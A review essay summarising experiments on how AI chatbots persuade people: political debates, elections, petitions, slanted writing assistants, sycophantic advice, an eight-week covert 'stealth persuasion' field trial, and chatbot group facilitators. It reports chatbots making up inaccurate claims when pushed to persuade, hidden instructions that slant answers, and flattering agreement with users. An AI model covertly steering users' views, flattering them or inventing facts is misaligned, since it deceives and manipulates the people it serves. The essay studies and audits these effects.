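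The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as "Denmark gets over half its electricity from wind". Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. This doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or how confident it sounds.

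The contest with human experts is a better test. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only 7. Shorter replies also have less room for examples and explanation, so the test is stronger evidence that volume matters than that checkable claims do.

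Chen and colleagues gave their first four models the same instruction to use facts, and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, a similar instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They had another model rate the conversations for ten techniques. Urging the user to act, for example by calling a state representative, was associated with larger changes of mind, but naming sources and giving numbers were not. GPT-5 often urged users to act when it had no special instructions, which may explain why its effect fell so much when it was told to concentrate on evidence. The association could also arise because chatbots suggest calling a representative mainly to users who already seem convinced.

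Supplying facts therefore reliably makes some chatbots more persuasive, but other methods work too. The result for GPT-5 also suggests that an instruction's effect on one model poorly predicts its effect on another.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate.

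The errors look more like a by-product of the persuasion than a cause of it. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more errors and was no more persuasive. In *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that a chatbot pushed to produce more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up.

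People don't seem to notice false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A chatbot therefore loses little persuasive power by making errors, so the pressure to be accurate has to come from its developer or operator.

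### Elections

Voters usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about planning law or college fees. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates before three elections, as Waldron (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

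Support rose only slightly among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Lin and colleagues found the largest shift when about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Familiarity could explain much of this pattern. Americans have probably heard most of what a chatbot can say about Trump after his three presidential campaigns, but the psychedelics measure was new to many voters. If so, chatbots could matter most in local contests and referendums, where people know the least and have the most reason to ask a chatbot for information.

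The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, however, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. A politically balanced group of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Waldron quotes a researcher who compares this with social media, where users on the right also share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the errors from what people on each side write.

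Experiments by Chen and colleagues also found a larger effect on the Democratic side, as with Harris. GPT-5 changed the share of participants on its side by 20.9 percentage points when it argued for the more Democratic position and by 11.9 when it argued for the more Republican one. The chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, so the side each participant heard was not random. The gap may therefore reflect how easily each group was persuaded, as well as how well the model argued each side. If the gap does come from the models, giving both parties the same chatbot would help one more than the other.

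### Whether the effects last and lead to action

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the effect of a single conversation is therefore gone within a year. The remainder is still useful evidence that some people really changed their minds, because people who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to keep doing so months later.

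Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 14,779 people in the UK were asked to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, average support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, less than the usual threshold for a small effect.

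The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but a comparison of eight strategies in the second experiment gave a similar result. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies, which included asking people to plan when and how they would act.

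Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons doesn't need more facts, but may need a nudge to sign. A study that measures only opinions would miss the extra signatures, which matters because turnout among existing supporters can decide a close vote.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar result for donations when they let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Signing a petition takes little effort and the bonus was small, so the results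 may not apply to larger commitments such as joining a party or getting a vaccine.

### What weakens the effect

Telling people that they are talking to an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them, seems to offer little protection. The participants in the election experiments knew both, and many changed their minds anyway. In one of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a group learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and its effect on them was not noticeably smaller.

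A more specific warning did better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing and 15 other political questions, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second experiment, one group also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no clear difference.

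The figure may understate the warning's benefit. The chatbot mostly argued against people's starting opinions, and there was no group without a persuasive conversation, so some of the change in the unwarned group was probably the usual drift of extreme ratings back toward the middle. A warning can't reduce that drift, so it may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that it made people wary of political persuasion in particular, but they did not test whether it also made people resist accurate corrections. Participants read the warning immediately before a conversation of exactly the kind it described. People might soon stop reading a notice that appears above every chat, whatever its topic.

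Distrust of AI offers some protection by itself. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier studies in which people who trusted AI less changed their minds less after talking to it. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the warning experiments because people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions.

### Whether persuasion by facts is a harm or a benefit

The best case for persuasive chatbots comes from research on conspiracy theories. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then answered those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another, both large effects. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence wouldn't change such beliefs because people hold them for other reasons, such as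 distrust of officials or loyalty to a group.

In their 2026 study of 2,193 Americans, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes of the chatbot's effect one at a time. The chatbot remained effective when they halved the length of its replies, presented the exchange as a debate or told it to inform people without trying to persuade them. A single message that answered the person's own reasons also worked. Only forbidding the chatbot to use evidence and reasoned argument made it much less effective. Waldron mentions a related experiment in which the chatbot worked even when people believed they were talking to a human expert, so deference to a machine can't be the main explanation.

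These results suggest that people change their minds because they hear evidence that is new to them, which is a good reason to do so. Ethan Porter, a political scientist interviewed by Scientific American, welcomes the political experiments because they show that people don't simply reject facts that contradict their beliefs.

But the philosopher Adina Roskies points out in that article that the same openness makes people vulnerable to false facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and they cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. How far true claims can mislead depends on the question. Nearly all the good evidence indicates that the moon landings took place, so a chatbot that piles up facts about them will tend to bring people closer to the truth. But a chatbot can make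 a one-sided case for either position on the minimum wage without a single false statement, leaving the user better informed about only that side.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that a chatbot should be compared with whatever it replaces. Much political advertising is selective or misleading, and in their experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. By that standard, an accurate chatbot that argues for one party could improve on the party's leaflets, but it would be a poor replacement for a newspaper that reports both sides or a chatbot that isn't told to take a side.

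### What these experiments leave out

Researchers pay participants to take part, whereas other people would have to want to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for ten minutes. In the contest with human experts, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the effect after five to ten months was 1.9 points. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation, the electorate's average opinion would have moved by less than a tenth of a point by then. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect, although the title of a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that they don't easily do so.

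The standard experiment also tests each person alone. Participants don't discuss the question with a spouse who heard the opposite case, read a rival campaign's reply or see how their friends intend to vote. Such contact might undo a shift in opinion or spread it to people who never used the chatbot, and the experiment can't show which.

The size of a chatbot's effect on each person doesn't determine its effect on the group, even when people never talk to one another. Suppose that half of a group rates a policy at 30 and the other half at 70, and that a chatbot can move anyone by 10 points. If it argues against each person's own view, the ratings become 40 and 60, and the average stays at 50. If it argues for the policy with everyone, they become 40 and 80, and the average rises to 60. A standard experiment would measure an effect of 10 points in both cases. A yes-or-no vote would also be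 tied in both cases, because nobody has crossed the middle of the scale.

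## Influence that users did not ask for

Outside the laboratory, most people open a chatbot for reasons other than political argument, such as finishing a letter or working out how to handle a quarrel with a sister. The chatbot can still influence them through the angle it takes, the words it suggests or how readily it agrees with them.

### A slant in the conversation

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether a chatbot can shift opinions through framing alone, without false or different facts. They had 336 Americans rate how much the US should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. Average ratings fell by 0.44 points with a chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with a neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with one that favoured increases.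 Only the chatbot that favoured increases had an effect that differed from the neutral one's by a statistically significant amount.

This is weak evidence about framing, because both slanted chatbots had hidden instructions to convince the user. Both also had to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one by stressing lower deficits and the other by defending essential spending, so they differed more in the side they argued for than in the values they appealed to.

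Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot that clashes with their values, but their figures give it little support. After talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 34% of conservatives wanted more defence spending than before, compared with 26% of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Each group had 35 people, so the difference is three people. Among liberals, 11% lowered their rating after hearing the case for increases, compared with 13% after a neutral conversation.

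Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran a larger test as a pilot for the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had one of two hidden instructions. Under one, the chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health and did not volunteer any harms. Under the other, it gave both sides roughly equal weight. Among the 2,922 people who answered a survey while the instructions were in force, those with the one-sided chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. They were less convinced that heavy use harms young people, but not clearly more convinced that social media keeps friends and families connected. The chatbot's silence about harms may therefore have mattered more than its arguments for the benefits. The effect fell to 0.10 after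 three weeks, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

The one-sided instruction also told the chatbot to persuade, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of framing either. But both groups discussed the same subject with the same models, which makes the pilot a reasonable comparison of one-sided and balanced answers.

### Help with writing

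A writing assistant can influence people without holding a conversation. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made its suggestions favour either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. Both the posts and the writers' answers in a later survey shifted towards the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". The assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others, so a writer can drift towards them without being drawn into an argument.

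When a writer argued strongly against the view the assistant was meant to promote, GPT-3 tended to continue the writer's argument. To keep it on the assigned side, the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant of this kind may do more to help people finish the argument they have started than to change it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested slanted assistants on more contentious subjects in their 2026 paper *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with the assistant ended up closer to its position than people who didn't, by almost half a point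 on a five-point scale. Roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Even writers who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Reading a suggestion mid-sentence may be enough to cause this shift, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from other writers. Using the suggestions probably adds to the effect, because they had less influence when participants only read them as ordinary text.

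*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this could happen even to people who think carefully about each suggestion. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions were slanted towards one side. For example, someone unsure about the death penalty might agree with a suggestion that an execution can't be undone, write a paragraph about it and never consider deterrence. The study did not test this explanation by changing one factor at a time, so it remains only a plausible account of the earlier results.

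Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. But in Orchinik and Rand's study, a warning roughly halved the effect of a chatbot that argued openly. People may find it easier to resist an argument than to notice what they did not think of. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This is a one-person version of Berger and colleagues' proposal to collect human and AI judgements separately.

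These assistants had instructions to take a side, but assistants without such instructions also change how opinions come across. In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI versions, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers rated the writers of the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. When one model clearly changed readers' impressions, neither of the others clearly changed them in the opposite direction.

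Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. However, warning them that it tends to changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. The distortion shrank when a model trained on readers' ratings chose among several AI drafts, but writers were then less willing to accept the AI's text.

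In further experiments with a total of 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and more distorting AI text was more persuasive. The distortion makes both supporters and opponents of a proposal sound surer than they are, so it does not favour one side. A council that received hundreds of AI-assisted letters might therefore correctly judge which side had more support but overestimate how divided the town was.

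### Advice that agrees with the user

Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with their existing views. Many people fear that this pushes users further in the direction they were already leaning. If so, two people with opposite leanings who consulted the same chatbot would end up further apart.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to the chatbot first. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's inclination than against it, but the conversation still narrowed the gap between the two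 sides' decisions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

The information in the replies seems to explain much of this. Someone who has thought only of reasons to keep the money can learn from a reply that lists five such reasons and three for sharing it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. People who are used to flattery may also discount it. Views converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, though regular users may differ in other ways.

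When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to agree with users even more, people with opposite inclinations converged less, though they ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which weakens the worry that customer demand will lead companies to keep making chatbots more flattering. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so the main result probably isn't specific to one chatbot.

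Most of these decisions had little to do with a person's pride or relationships. Conlon and Schwardmann mention an experiment on personal conflicts in which a chatbot told to be sycophantic left people less willing to make amends than one told to challenge them. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ordinary AI advice makes people more stubborn than they would be without it.

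Moving people closer together can still make a group's average worse, as in the earlier example of four people who consulted the same chatbot. Even good individual advice can add up to a bad result. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom had up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and this changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Cutting back is often sensible for one household, but if millions do it at once, shops sell less and some people lose income, a problem economists call the paradox of thrift.

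A chatbot that adapts to its users may lose some of its own slant. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to oppose them. The chatbot's stated position moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, mostly towards neutral. The people's positions moved by 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points in a control group that had no conversation.

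The chatbot may still have persuaded some people. The control group read a statement opposing their view, so the comparison measures only how much the debate added to a written argument. With about 80 people in each group, the study also couldn't rule out an added effect of almost half a point. The evidence that the chatbot shifted its own position is clearer. That shift matters across a population because people who argue back may get a weaker version of any slant a company has built in, while people who don't know enough to argue back would get it at full strength.

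### Personalisation and repeated use

A chatbot that remembers its user might be more influential than one that does not. Jiang and colleagues gave some of their chatbots information about the user's background and opinions. These chatbots moved slightly more, but the difference for people was far too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the small benefit from personal information in the large persuasion experiments, but all of these studies used single conversations.

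In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied relationship advice over five days. Each day, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group used a chatbot with no memory, another used one that received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third used one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at a similar rate in all three groups.

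After one session, participants with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its suggestions than those with the ordinary one. The chatbot meant to remember earlier conversations had none to draw on yet, so the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference, rather than the personal information. Willingness to follow the advice then rose in every group, most steeply among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

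By the end, people in the ordinary and memory groups said they were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If they also asked those people less often, they would hear fewer independent opinions, and their mistakes would depend more on the chatbot's. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whom people later asked. Every group also talked to a chatbot every day, so the experiment cannot show how a group without one would have changed over the same week. It is therefore stronger evidence that personalisation adds little than that repeated use causes the changes.

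### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A company that wanted to change public opinion could use stealth persuasion, secretly instructing its chatbot to slip political arguments into conversations about other things. Slight pushes repeated over weeks might change opinions more than a single debate, especially if they came from an assistant that people know and trust. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with a chatbot service they built.

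The service resembled commercial ones, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. Users could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and had them use the service for four weeks before the main experiment, paying them to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking political claims. Over those weeks, average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

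The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot was instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, which means regular, unconditional payments to everyone. A control group used the same service without this instruction. The third group also used the ordinary service, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants in all three groups were paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

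The chatbot's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then mention basic income as one relevant idea and add a sentence or two for or against it. For example, someone asking how to budget after losing a job might read that some people propose a guaranteed monthly payment for situations like this. The chatbot could do this only once per conversation and had to leave the subject out if it didn't fit. A second model checked the additions and removed closing paragraphs that looked forced.

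Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and a chatbot has many chances to bring it up in everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to job losses caused by AI.

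| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, in words | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
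| Increase in feeling that it was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The single overt conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as the eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and did not clearly grow over seven weekly surveys. Both results come from the same pool of people and concern the same policy, so differences between participants or topics can't explain the gap. The timing is less comparable, because people answered immediately after the overt conversation but might have last read a stealth argument weeks earlier.

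### Why the stealth effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups received these additions, so they did not bias the comparison. They raised the final share to 60%. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

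More divisive issues would have given a chatbot fewer natural openings to argue a position. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

But lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Even when adjusted for exposure, the estimated effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues also used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of the group predicted to give the most had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more.

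One reason may be that a passing remark is a weak argument. The overt chatbot wrote about four times as many words on basic income, in a conversation devoted to it, and could answer objections. The stealth chatbot made its remarks while the user was trying to do something else. The stealth chatbot also argued less forcefully against basic income than for it, often mentioning the benefits before expressing doubts. It moved opponents towards the policy by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. The overt conversation moved supporters more than it moved opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade in general.

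The effect of the remarks may also have faded quickly. The estimated stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation where the subject could naturally come up within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the main result and people who had recently discussed money may differ from the rest. If the effect does fade quickly, a company would have to keep repeating the message to maintain even a small effect.

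### What users noticed

The stealth chatbot was more noticeable than the researchers intended. Its users were more likely than the control group to say that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences are small, but so was the persuasion that caused them. If a company's chatbot argued more often or more forcefully, it would probably persuade more users, but the company would also lose more customers.

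The commercial cost is less certain than those answers suggest. Users of the stealth chatbot trusted the service as much as other users did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. Being paid to use it each week may have kept annoyed people from leaving, but many users of commercial chatbots also have reasons to stay, such as a saved history or an employer's subscription.

Most users of the slanted writing assistants, by contrast, thought the suggestions were balanced. Influence may be hardest to notice when it concerns what the user is already working on. A suggested sentence about the death penalty looks like help to someone writing on that subject, whereas a remark about basic income may look out of place in a conversation about budgeting.

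Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can also look for stealth persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies. An auditor could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This would work best for detecting a change in the chatbot's instructions, and less well for detecting a slant that was there from the start, since the auditor would have no earlier answers to compare.

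### What the field experiment leaves open

Several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than a company could expect in practice. Velez and colleagues paid people to have ten conversations a week and changed the service to encourage economic topics. They also chose an issue where opinions should be easy to change, so they expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

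Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The chatbot could spend only a sentence or two on the subject. The researchers did not give it slanted sources or train it to be persuasive, and post-training can make a large difference to persuasiveness. Participants had used the service for only four weeks beforehand and knew that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also argue for the same general outlook across hundreds of topics, which would give it far more chances to influence users but also give auditors more chances to notice.

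A small average effect could still decide a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations toward one side would turn an even split into about 51.4% for that side. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's own view, whereas a campaign for basic income would make the same case to everyone and could gain little from people who already agreed.

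The experiment does not test how a slanted answer affects users who raise the subject themselves. Its chatbot had to work persuasion into conversations about something else, and most conversations gave it no opportunity. Someone who asks whether basic income would work expects a full answer and has a reason to read it. The social media pilot was closer to this situation, and its effect was 0.17 standard deviations, five times that of the eight weeks of stealth persuasion. But the researchers paid those participants to raise the subject. People who bring up politics without being paid may be unusually interested in it and harder to persuade, or they may be undecided and looking for help.

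The experiment also cannot show whether chatbots make people's opinions more alike. The control group used the same models for the same eight weeks, so if those models led everyone to consider the same arguments or adopt the same phrases, the change would appear in both groups and comparing them would not reveal it. Detecting it would require a comparison with people who used no chatbot or very different ones.

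## Experiments on groups that deliberate with a chatbot

Researchers have begun putting chatbots into live groups, usually a few strangers typing in a shared chat, and recording what the groups decide.

In these groups the chatbot often runs the discussion as a facilitator. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a facilitator can intervene. Process interventions structure the discussion, for example by inviting a quiet member to speak. Content interventions add a judgement, a recommendation or new information. In practice structure and content are hard to separate, so a chatbot that provides only structure could still steer the group.

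### Helping a group pool what its members know

Groups often decide badly even when their members know enough between them to decide well, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. For example, three people might be choosing between two job candidates. Each knows a different strength of candidate A, and all three know the same two strengths of candidate B. Each person alone prefers B, and they will find out that A has more strengths only if they share what they know.

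Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a task of this kind. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, and each member received facts that made the same inferior city look best. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds. Neither facilitator had any information about the cities.

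Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help (0.61 standard deviations). Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o and 60% of the unaided groups would have chosen it. Many groups therefore mentioned enough evidence to identify the best city but chose another.

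*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three, who chose among candidates for a university post. The facilitator, GPT-5, didn't know the candidates' ratings either. During the discussion, it decided whether to summarise, nudge a quiet member or raise an alternative when people seemed to agree too quickly. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private facilitator. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 with private facilitators and 15 of 46 with none.

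Part of this gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if it voted unanimously for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to reach a unanimous vote. A group that voted two to one for the right candidate counted as a failure, although most committees would have hired that person.

The starting opinions may also explain why the two studies' results differ. Alsobay and colleagues gave everyone a reason to prefer the same wrong city, so the members' errors didn't cancel and nobody had much reason to object. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to compare them. They also used a newer model, added the devil's advocate and told participants exactly how to score the candidates, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered.

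The devil's advocate also puts a particular option in front of the group, which goes beyond structuring the discussion. This was fairly safe when the model had no information about which candidate was best. But if a model tended to favour one kind of candidate, the same technique could bring up that kind more often than others.

### A facilitator that changed where money went

Many group decisions have no correct answer against which to judge a facilitator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members divided a budget among a new set of three charities on their own, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again on their own. The more closely a group's final answers agreed, the more those answers counted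 toward the actual donations.

In the first experiment, each of the 68 groups had a different model as facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group reach consensus. In the second experiment, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one, Gemini mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it worked from a list of common failures, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one. The order of the rounds was random in both experiments.

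| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Facilitator with list of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from members per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Members' rating of feeling heard, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator (percentage points) | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

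The facilitators changed some of the allocations without significantly increasing agreement. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for an increase. Groups gave Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator worked from the list of failures than when they had no facilitator.

This analysis was exploratory because Parisi and colleagues had not designed the study to look for shifts in particular charities. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference by luck. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in 1,000, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but a new experiment would have to confirm the difference. The evidence for another shift, towards an animal welfare charity in the first experiment, is weaker because that experiment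 had no comparison groups without a facilitator.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators gave weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. If one member suggests a split of 70, 20 and 10, and the facilitator restates it and asks what the others think, those numbers become the starting point for the discussion. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because repeating unusual proposals would push different groups in different directions unless most of those proposals happened to give less to Global Fund for Women.

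Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. But members' contributions were no more equal with one, a mismatch that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". The main evidence for this illusion is the reasons participants gave at the end for preferring a facilitator. When they rated how well they had been heard right after each round, the averages were nearly the same with and without a facilitator, so it isn't clear that people in general felt more included.

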